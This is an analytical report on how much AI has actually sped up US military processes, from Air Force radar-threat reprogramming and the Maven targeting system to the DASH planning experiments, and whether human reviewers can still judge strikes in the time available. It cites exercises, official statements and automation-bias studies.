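One new radar can require dozens of files. The wing supports about 70 systems of widely different ages, many with their own data formats. A description of the radar that suits one receiver may not suit another, so people have to adapt it for each system, and incompatible software slows them down.

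The wing posts the finished files on a classified network and notifies the units. How soon the files are loaded then depends on procedure. The message that clears a file for use is "authorization, not direction, to load software", and a commander decides whether to load it. At the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea, mechanics must wait for approval from the operations group commander, the deputy commander or the mission director. On some aircraft they also have to remove equipment that could start a fire and refit it afterwards, which takes several hours.

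Vedula and colleagues asked the specialists responsible for each step how long it takes. The times in the emergency column below assume that the work has top priority and involves only one enemy radar or jammer.

| Step | Emergency | Typical | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | When the enemy transmits |
| Sort the data automatically | Seconds | Seconds | Computing |
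| Identify the signal | 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | Analysts |
| Share the result | Minutes | 4 hours | Communications |
| Gather intelligence and model the radar | Days | 1 month | Analysts |
| Write the mission data file | Up to 1 week | 6 months | Engineers and gaps in intelligence |
| Test the file | Hours | Hours, plus any queue | Computing and test equipment |
| Load the file | 48 hours | 72 hours | Procedure |

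These are estimates from interviews completed in 2021, and nobody timed the work. The testing row is the least certain because the study gives the time to test a mission data file as a matter of hours, but its table lists nine months as the best case for the F-16, which appears to include changes to the aircraft's main software.

### The three-hour goal

The Air Force created the 350th wing in 2021, partly to bring scattered reprogramming units under one command. At the time, Koslov said, F-15s and B-52s received updates every quarter. In September 2023 he announced a "moonshot" goal of updating systems against the most dangerous threats within three hours of American pilots detecting the signal.

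Koslov later attributed the three hours to an Air Force instruction, but the service's public manual sets a goal of 24 hours for emergency changes, counted from when the Air Force validates the need for a change. The goal for urgent changes is 72 hours. For routine changes, the 51st Fighter Wing's March 2026 supplement allows 120 days from the wing's notice until every affected aircraft has the update.

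The 350th tested itself in early 2024 in Rapid Raven 24-1, an exercise that simulated 24 hours of combat operations. The planners chose threats on several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need new files. Staff recorded how long their work took, but the wing's own account, Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, gives none of the times. The exercise began with an emergency request for new files, so it did not test whether an aircraft could record the signal or send the recording home.

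That June, Koslov said that more than half of the wing's 70 systems met the three-hour mark, C4ISRNET reported. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reported this as "at least 35" systems and counted the three hours from when the wing receives intelligence on the threat, whereas the 2023 goal counted from when pilots detect it. The later definition leaves out the time needed to send data from the front, a step Koslov had said could not be done fast enough.

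The public evidence for the three-hour result is therefore a commander's summary of unpublished times for unnamed systems, and those times cover only the middle of the process. Koslov had little reason to invent the result, and it probably reflects a real improvement. But comparing it with quarterly updates exaggerates the gain, because a quarterly schedule shows how often the wing sent out files, not how long each file took to make. DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024) reports that Fenner, who took command in July 2024, said the wing had been used to an annual programme and found that it could go "pretty fast" in crisis mode. Some of the improvement therefore came from treating the job as an emergency.

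AI probably contributed little. After Rapid Raven, the wing's chief engineer listed AI tools and better communications among the things that could make it faster in future. In December 2024 Fenner was still looking for software to pick out unusual signals in the recordings, and was "not sold yet" on the products available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Aircraft still sent back their data after landing, for engineers to go through.

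Progress on the F-35 has been large but is harder to compare with the three-hour goal. DOT&E found that in 2017 the laboratory that writes the aircraft's files expected to need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set, and was working with cumbersome software and outdated equipment. By October 2024 the squadron responsible had halved its production time for the Marine Corps' F-35s and "cut days off" the schedule. If halving the time saved days, the work still took days, though that may be the routine schedule and an emergency file could be quicker.

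Fenner wanted to beat three hours but refused to name a new target, because he thought people would relax once they reached it. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge his wing's progress. In September 2025, for example, he reported that times had halved but gave neither the old figure nor the new one, and those times were for signals that disrupt the enemy rather than for lists of threats. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's testers had found no new combat capability in the previous year's upgrades to the F-35's software. Mission data files are separate from that software, so the finding does not show that threat updates were late, but it matters for threats that a new file alone cannot counter. Vedula and colleagues found programmers adding workarounds to mission data files because changes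 to the main software took too long.

### A corrected file that nobody loaded

Red Flag is a large US Air Force exercise in which crews fight simulated enemies. At a Red Flag before September 2023, a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from its mission data files, and "lost" several aircraft. Intelligence staff on the ground collected the data and sent it to engineers at Eglin, who analysed it and returned a corrected file before the unit's next mission.

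The unit did not know that the file had arrived. Its jets flew the next day with the old file and again suffered losses to the same threat. When they returned, the wing told the unit that it already had the update. Mechanics loaded it, and the following day the threat shot down none of the jets. Koslov, who told the story, blamed the force's unfamiliarity with the process.

Faster analysis would not have saved any aircraft on the second day. Suppose the file took 15 hours to produce and AI had cut that to one. The unit would still have flown without it. Even if the unit had loaded the file as soon as it arrived, saving 14 hours would have made no difference, because the next mission was a day away. Production speed matters more when aircraft fly often. If missions leave every six hours, a file that takes three hours is ready for the next mission, while one that takes 15 hours is too late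 for the next two.

The human delay arose because the unit lacked information that a phone call could have supplied, not because anyone was weighing a decision. Under the manual, reprogramming centres were already supposed to contact units directly about critical messages. Vedula and colleagues had noticed the same weakness. Units received a generic notice, then had to find the update and work out whether it applied to their aircraft and region. They recommended sending the right file to the right unit automatically, which needs ordinary networking more than AI.

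The case is a single anecdote from an exercise, told by a commander making a point about training. The pilots had also faced the threat twice before the third mission and may have changed their tactics, so the new file may not explain all of the improvement.

### Reprogramming near the front

Koslov wanted to keep reprogrammers together at central sites, but the US Army has been trying to move some of the work closer to its soldiers. At Project Convergence, an experiment in the California desert, Army units requested, developed and deployed new jamming payloads in less than 24 hours, according to DefenseScoop's *Army evaluates several evolving electronic warfare concepts at Project Convergence* (2025). A separate team took a few days to produce software that let several types of equipment automatically classify a signal they could not previously recognise.

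Processing and classifying an unknown signal to develop a countermeasure previously took up to several months. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the new software recognised the signal but did not necessarily counter it. The trial also had the developers' attention, which a unit in a large war could not count on.

The Army is also trying to avoid rewriting the same technique for every device. *Army researchers speed up delivery of electromagnetic warfare capabilities* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a programme that uses a common software format to move a proven technique to other hardware within hours, with no further development. The programme is meant to reduce the same duplication that forces the Air Force to build dozens of files for one radar.

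AI has a larger role in a tool that the Army began developing in 2025. A soldier would describe the target and the available equipment in speech or text, and the tool would write the code for a suitable signal. Breaking Defense's *‘All about time’* reported that the tool was an early prototype and that one of its two components still lacked formal permission to operate, which often takes months to get. In an earlier trial, soldiers used the other component to generate a signal that jammed a digital mobile radio.

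Such a tool could save significant time once a soldier knows what to jam. But many digital radios follow published standards, so jamming one is easier than countering a radar mode that nobody has seen. The soldier in the Army's example already knows the name of the enemy system. Someone would still have to identify an unfamiliar signal before asking for a response to it.

Both services also lose time to secrecy rules, which can keep recordings on separate networks where an AI model cannot compare them. Colonel Gary Brock, who manages electronic warfare requirements at Army Cyber Command, complained in 2024 of the "inordinate amount of time" spent moving data between classification levels. The Army's data project therefore includes common formats, automatic sorting of signals and a guide to what should be secret, according to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Radio Frequency Data Pilot shaping Army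 warfighting operations in the electromagnetic spectrum* (2025). Smith's *350th SWW assesses EW integration, data at Bamboo Eagle 25-1* describes an exercise in which the Air Force's 350th converted recordings from several aircraft, at different classification levels, into one format that its engineers could study in one place.

### Three hours may still be too slow

Vedula and colleagues concluded that the most advanced threats, radars that change their signals during a battle, require updates within seconds to minutes. The other three groups of threats they considered allow more time. Updates can take a year or more for slowly changing radars studied in peacetime, weeks to months for priority threats in peacetime, and hours or days in a conflict with a less capable enemy.

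Three hours would be soon enough for every group except the last. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 2,700 kilometres in that time, so it would usually be out of the radar's reach or shot down before the file was ready.

The requirement comes from interviews, doctrine and scenarios, and reflects how quickly enemy radars can change or soon could. Vedula and colleagues did not measure how many aircraft a faster update would save. They compare reprogramming with sharing intelligence about the threat and coordinating an attack on it, which might take a few dozen minutes. Reprogramming is worth the effort only if it is quicker than that, so a file that takes three hours is too slow.

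They also doubted that automating the existing process could close the gap. Experts told them basic automation might make the process up to ten times faster, at best shortening one part from months to days. Speeding up one step would lengthen the queue at the next. The study therefore recommended moving much of the work onto the aircraft, using onboard learning of a kind still in trials.

Updating systems against a signal they have not met would require changes to aircraft and policy as well as a better algorithm. On many aircraft, engineers cannot change the electronic warfare software without retesting other systems, so the study proposed packaging it separately from the flight controls. Aircraft would also need more computing power to run the algorithms and shared formats for the data they use. Policy would have to change because the law and Air Force rules separate intelligence aircraft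 from combat aircraft and limit how analysts can use recordings from combat aircraft.

### How much of the process AI can shorten

Based on the emergency estimates from 2021, the whole process takes roughly 13.5 days if "days" of intelligence work means three days, writing the file takes a full week and testing it takes 12 hours. Identifying the signal, modelling the radar and writing the file account for 74 per cent of that time. Making those three steps ten times faster would cut the total to 4.5 days, and making them instant would cut it to 3.5.

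On these figures, people were the slowest part, as advocates of automation argue, but almost all the time went on preparing a response rather than choosing one. AI models have become much better at writing software since 2021, so the experts' tenfold limit is probably too low for this kind of work.

The calculation changes if the 350th can now analyse a threat, write the file and test it in three hours. With 24 hours to record the signal and 48 to load the file, the total is 75 hours, and doing the wing's part instantly would make the process only 4 per cent faster. A unit at war would probably move more quickly, as the Red Flag unit did once it knew about its file. If recording took four hours and loading took six, the total would be 13 hours, and doing the wing's part instantly would make the process 30 per cent faster. Most of the delay would still come from capturing the signal, moving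 data over links the enemy is attacking, and getting mechanics to the aircraft.

AI could help more with the volume of updates. Koslov said that the wing would have to prioritise on the first night of a war with China, and that the three-hour turnaround was "not going to be everything". If an enemy revealed 20 new radar modes that night and each affected 35 systems, the wing would face 700 updates at once. Software that drafted and checked most of them could allow emergency treatment for threats that would otherwise wait for days, even if it did not deliver the most urgent file any sooner.

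## How much faster targeting has become

When jamming cannot defeat a radar, forces may destroy it with a missile or a bomb. US officials report larger gains in speed from using AI in the steps leading to such a strike than the Air Force has reported for reprogramming. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take "hours and sometimes even days", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He did not say which tasks he meant, and AI has sped up some parts of the kill chain far more than others.

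### How the Maven Smart System works

The US military now handles much of this work in the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The system grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video automatically. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

The Maven software first combines data on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The sources can include satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, many in formats that other military systems cannot read.

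Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. The models can lose accuracy when conditions change. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers at one exercise noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm perform worse, and worked with its developers to improve it.

Once a user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval and then to the unit that will fire. Analysts use the same system to assess the damage. In Iran, Maven could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

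Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, which lets users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The first such model was Claude, made by Anthropic, but the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier.

Before Maven, people copied target detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The software still does more on its own in some tasks than in others. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that outsiders do not know how closely people supervised each task in Iran.

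### Finding targets

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts without such software spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is right, people slowed the work mainly by gathering data rather than by making judgements. By the speed-up formula, making the data-gathering ten times faster would have made the whole job 7.9 times as fast, while making the analysis instant would have made it only 1.03 times as fast.

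Faster data-gathering also makes analysis a larger share of the total time. If gathering becomes ten times faster, analysis rises from 3 per cent of the total to 24 per cent. If gathering becomes a hundred times faster, analysis takes up 76 per cent. Cukor's estimate therefore counts against the claim that human judgement was the slowest step before automation, but supports the argument that it becomes the slowest step once machines gather the data.

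His estimate is loose, and he was describing a problem that his own programme set out to solve. The estimate also measures how analysts spent their working day, not how long each target took. Ten analysts gathering data at the same time could have finished a target sooner than one analyst, even if each still spent 97 per cent of the day gathering data.

Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Some of that gain may come from faster delivery of the images rather than from AI.

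The change in volume is probably larger. Commanders can't target a launcher that appears only in images nobody has reviewed, however quickly they make decisions. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts.

### Planning a strike

The most detailed public figures on planning come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025. Programmers built planning tools, and the Air Force compared the tools' results with those of military staff working by hand. After the first experiment, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

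In DASH 2, seven teams, six of them from companies, had two weeks to write software that picks the best available weapon for an identified target. The developers first watched crews do the job unaided, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's official account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten.

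The wait for a set of plans fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, a 120-fold reduction. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain, but that figure compares throughput, the number of plans produced per second.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said the errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. According to the official account, the software was as accurate as people, and one change to one algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Neither account gives the share of the people's plans that were valid.

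The eight seconds do not include the time an officer needs to weed out the bad plans. If checking a plan takes one minute, checking all ten brings the total to just over ten minutes, only 1.6 times as fast as planning by hand. If 70 per cent of the plans are sound and the officer stops at the first good one, the total averages about a minute and a half, ten times as fast as planning by hand. More output can mean more checking. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At a minute each, an officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them.

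DASH 3, in September 2025, was harder. American, Canadian and British staff had to write courses of action, which are plans that assign forces, routes and timing. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike, to obscure ones, such as gathering intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

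According to the same account, the software is "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves 1.9 minutes, which doesn't quite match "under one minute". The two figures may describe different tools or problems.

The accuracy figures are for the best AI tool and typical human crews. Using the best human crew's score would probably have narrowed the gap, and the official account does not give the accuracy of the other tools. An air force would buy the best tool, so 97 per cent is a reasonable guide to what it might get. But it would also use planners trained for the job, which the Air Force deliberately did not do in DASH 3. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the problems took participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure.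 One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare equipment.

Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Unlike the best software, people forgot parts of it under stress. The developers of the 97 per cent tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use.

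The test mostly left out weather because the simulation could not fully include it. Staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This gap is significant because Claude's example of an error in DASH 2 involved weather.

The difference between 48 and 97 per cent is still large. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft a workable plan for an unfamiliar problem much sooner than staff who have never faced it, but weaker evidence about experienced planners working on familiar problems. None of the tools was ready for operations at the time, and one participant described some of their plans as "80% solutions" that people could build on. AI models have improved considerably since then, so the software might do better if the experiment were repeated.

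Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, completing that step instantly would shorten the process by 8 per cent.

### Approving the strike and reaching the target

US officials have said much less about how long approval takes. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Maven sends requests for approval electronically, which can save time in passing them along but doesn't shorten the time a commander takes to decide.

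The clearest measure of speed in combat comes from a different task, warning crews about Iranian threats. From the first day of the war, a small team at Air Force Special Operations Command used AI to rewrite Top Secret intelligence at a lower classification and send it to drones and crewed aircraft. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told the Senate that people had taken 20 to 30 minutes to get such a warning to a cockpit, while the new system took two or three seconds, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

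A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 125 kilometres in 25 minutes, far enough to come within range of a missile battery that the drone's crew doesn't know about. The tool cut latency by a factor of roughly 600, which could plausibly reduce losses. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft, but he gave no number.

His figure covers only the delivery of the warning. If finding the battery takes an hour and delivery takes 25 minutes, the crew gets the warning 1.4 times as fast when delivery becomes almost instant. The gain also depended on both software and a change of procedure, because the command put people "on the loop", supervising the system instead of handling each message. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, cites both Conley and Cooper as evidence of AI's speed in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated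 U.S. Operations in Iran*. Conley's evidence is much better because he names a task and gives its time before and after.

The table below lists the publicly reported times. They come from different settings, so adding them up would not give the length of any real kill chain.

| Step | Before | With AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive satellite images | Hours | Minutes, with possible targets marked | Official's remark |
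| Match weapons to targets | 16 minutes for three plans | 8 seconds for ten plans | Experiment (DASH 2) |
| Write courses of action | 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Experiment (DASH 3) |
| Approve the strike | No figure | No figure | None |
| Send a threat warning to a cockpit | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds | Commander's testimony |
| Fly to the target | Depends on distance | Unchanged | Physics |
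| Assess damage and list new targets | No figure | Minutes | Press account |

Flight time limits the benefit of faster planning. If planning takes 19 minutes, as it did for people in DASH 3, and the aircraft then needs 30 minutes to reach the target, the whole process takes 49 minutes. Planning ten times as fast would cut that to 31.9 minutes, making the whole process 1.5 times as fast. Instant planning would make it only 1.6 times as fast.

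The 30 minutes is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Flight time | Total with planning by hand | Total with planning cut by 90% | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 22 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 4.5 |
| 30 minutes | 49 minutes | 31.9 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours 19 minutes | 2 hours 2 minutes | 1.1 |
| 18.5 hours | 18 hours 49 minutes | 18 hours 32 minutes | 1.02 |

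The last row is roughly the outward flight time of the B-2 bombers that struck Iran from the United States, whose round trip took 37 hours. The first row applies only if an aircraft is already close by when someone finds the target. US forces could keep aircraft over Iran more easily once they had weakened its air defences, so faster planning probably helped most after that.

Accuracy may save more time than speed does. If planners must start again whenever a plan is unworkable, people who succeed 48 per cent of the time need an average of about 40 minutes to produce a workable one. The best software takes 1.9 minutes per attempt and succeeds 97 per cent of the time, so it needs about two minutes. With a 30-minute flight, the total falls from 70 minutes to 32, making the chain 2.2 times as fast. This assumes that someone spots each faulty plan at once. A plan that fails only when the aircraft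 arrives would waste far more time.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

Advocates of Maven often cite Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system with software companies. The exercises begin with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff.

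This comparison measures savings in staff. If the two cells performed equally well, the newer one needed a hundredth of the staff but was no faster. Probasco gives no time per target for either cell. CSET nevertheless cites the exercise as showing that Maven can "accelerate targeting processes".

An army that kept all 2,000 people could staff 100 cells of 20 and handle 100 times as many targets, if it had enough targets, aircraft and ammunition. A cell of 20 is also easier to move and hide than one of 2,000, which may matter as much as speed against an enemy that can strike headquarters.

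The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the 2,000 staff may have done jobs that the corps left to people outside its cell. Even if the saving in staff were 90 per cent instead of 99, it would still be very large.

Army leaders' next goal is to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting the targets they reject as well as those they choose. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

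### A thousand targets on the first day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it used for comparison. It also cites an unnamed official who believes that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. These estimates come without a definition of "faster", so readers cannot check them against the war.

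The first day's total also depended on work done long before. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against "this particular target set". He said strikes had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets", according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). The U.S. Department of War's own report of the briefing, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026), repeats both points.

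Caine gave no exact number, and he spoke 57 hours into the war, so his "hundreds" is not a count for the first day. Most of that day's targets were probably on a list before the first aircraft took off. Planning a day of air missions normally takes 72 hours, so planners would ordinarily have started planning the first day's missions three days earlier.

A firmer figure for the whole campaign comes from Caine, who said that by 8 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. He said more than 4,000 of these, or about 31 per cent, were "dynamic" targets that emerged during the fighting. On 31 March, Hegseth had defined a dynamic strike as one in which the pilot receives a new target during the flight, according to Iran Watch. The other 9,000 or so targets were presumably hit in planned strikes, though staff may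 have planned many of these after the war began.

AI may have helped choose even the targets selected before the war, since Central Command was already using Maven in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets and turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". If the software picked out a missile depot before the war, it saved analysts' labour but did not shorten any decision made in battle.

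RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, by Burak Oktenli, contrasts the 2026 campaign with the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners had chosen the targets and weapons for the 2025 strike years ahead, so the crews had no major choices left to make and faster decision-making would not have helped them. Oktenli describes the 2026 campaign as "improvised at machine tempo". Caine's account suggests that the two operations differed less than this, at least on the first day of the 2026 campaign.

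The pace of strikes fell after that day. The averages below are approximate because they come from running totals that US officials announced and rounded down.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5 to 12 | 3,500 | 440 |
| Days 13 to 30 | 5,500 | 310 |
| Days 31 to 38 | 2,000 | 250 |

CSIS's own estimate, reported by Al-Monitor, was similar, at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. The pace fell even as staff gained practice with the software, which suggests that the campaign was limited by something other than choosing targets, such as the number of aircraft and munitions available or the number of targets worth hitting. Stanley said that the war had shown a need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list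 "had been mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Faster selection could matter more for dynamic targets, such as a missile launcher that may drive off within minutes of firing. US forces struck about 105 dynamic targets a day on average and 200 in a single night at the end of March, when Caine said air superiority was allowing a shift towards mobile targets. But these are counts of strikes and don't show how long each target took.

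A few minutes made no difference against many of the other targets. The White House counted 1,450 targets in Iran's defence industry, and factories do not move. An attacker loses little by taking longer to check a fixed target. This is relevant to errors such as the first day's strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

Al-Monitor assumes that Maven played a central role in the tempo. That is plausible, because analysts working across eight or nine separate systems would have struggled to manage thousands of targets in a month. How much Maven contributed is unknown, since the United States also had two aircraft carriers, hundreds of fighters and a month to move forces into position.

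### Data that the software cannot reach

Maven works well for targeting partly because the Pentagon has spent years connecting it to the relevant sensors. CSET examined two processes where that work remains to be done: supplying ammunition to Army artillery and missile units, and planning the daily air missions. In both, the main obstacle was getting the data; writing the software was easier. Much of the data planners need exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designed itself.

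Saving 17 minutes on a course of action, as in DASH 3, would shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions by 0.4 per cent at most. CSET argues that AI could let the Air Force rethink the whole cycle, which would save far more time, but only if the software could read the units' data.

DASH avoided this problem by giving every participant the same short package of documents. It also used unclassified imitations of real data, because getting permission to run new software on classified networks can take months. Stanley called these permissions one of the "clear bottlenecks" in his department and said that going from asking companies for proposals to approving the software for use could take 18 months. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that restrictive data rules and duplicated work were slowing the Pentagon's effort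 to link the services' command systems, according to CSIS.

For now, a headquarters could have software that drafts a plan for an air strike in under a minute and still wait hours for a maintenance unit to send a spreadsheet showing which aircraft can fly.

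## Whether a person can still judge in the time left

Software can now draft a strike plan in under a minute, but US commanders say a person still approves every strike. That approval is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. If the person has no time to find them, that person's approval does little to support the second premise of the case for automation, that machines can take over decisions without losing accuracy.

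### What judgement requires

The engineer Mica Endsley divided awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy proposal by Jacqueline Viteznik of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies these levels to weapons. For example, an air defence operator must perceive an object descending towards the battery before they can understand that it is on the route friendly aircraft use to return to base and predict that it will soon turn towards the runway.

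The operator must also be able to refuse, which requires authority, a control that stops the weapon in time, and some confidence that superiors will not punish a refusal that turns out to be wrong. A Soviet officer exercised this kind of judgement in 1983 when he dismissed a false missile warning.

A person in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a person on the loop supervises a machine that acts unless someone stops it. This difference matters most when the operator takes too long to decide, because the chance to fire is lost in the first case and the machine fires in the second.

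An officer may also click "approve" without understanding the target or having any real chance to say no. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, calls such a person "structurally present but functionally absent" in *The Triage Trap* (2026). Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

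### How many seconds people need

The most precise evidence on timing comes from research on driving. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, a 2017 laboratory study, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they had seen on an overhead view of the road and estimated the cars' speeds. Their errors about the number and position of cars shrank as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

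Eriksson and Stanton measured something closer to a decision in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, also from 2017. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to retake control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. A rule that allowed only the median time would be too short in half of the cases, and individual times ranged from about two seconds to 26.

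These experiments apply only partly to weapons. A driver sees a familiar kind of scene through the windscreen and can usually brake if in doubt. An air defence operator sees a symbol that software has already interpreted, and holding fire may be fatal if the threat is real. Checking the symbol may mean calling another unit, which can take longer than a driver's check in the mirror. But a trained operator who has been following the screen for an hour starts out understanding the situation better than a driver who has been reading.

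The studies therefore give a plausible minimum time for perceiving a new scene, but they are much weaker evidence of how long an operator needs to decide that the software is wrong. The result on speed is also evidence against a very short review time, because an operator has to judge an aircraft's movement to predict where it is going.

### Accepting a wrong answer

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough, and it can occur even when the correct information is on the screen.

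In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. The researchers had told them that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

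Faulty decision aids can mislead trained people too. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. One group had no decision aid, one had a display that described the icing, and one had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, particularly if the display gave commands. Software that ranks weapons and proposes a strike plan is more like the display that gave commands.

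The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012 and, pooling results from health care, found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, a much smaller effect than the one on the students. These experiments show that wrong advice from software can lead people into mistakes, but none of them measured officers approving air strikes, so they don't show how often a strike reviewer would miss a mistake.

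Talbert argues that the main danger is a "triage trap", in which the software has removed every possible target but one before the commander looks. With automation bias, the commander still sees several targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. An extra minute would help little in the triage trap, because the commander has no alternatives to compare. Talbert would require software to show competing explanations and its own uncertainty, hide its confidence score until the analyst has made an initial judgement, and make a target as easy to question as to approve. He supports the argument with examples rather than measurements, but it fits the pilots' results, since the display that only described the icing left more of the decision to them.

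### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and uses software to help classify them. The findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, allow a fairly full reconstruction of what happened.

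The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The aircraft's flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. Engineers had written those criteria broadly to cover such missiles from all over the world. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that a missile was heading straight for them.

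The crew then sent an identification query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. They got no answer, and the board thought the most likely reason was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. Because a missile appeared to be approaching and nothing identified it as friendly, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did.

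According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide, but ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is more reliable because the board investigated this shootdown in detail.

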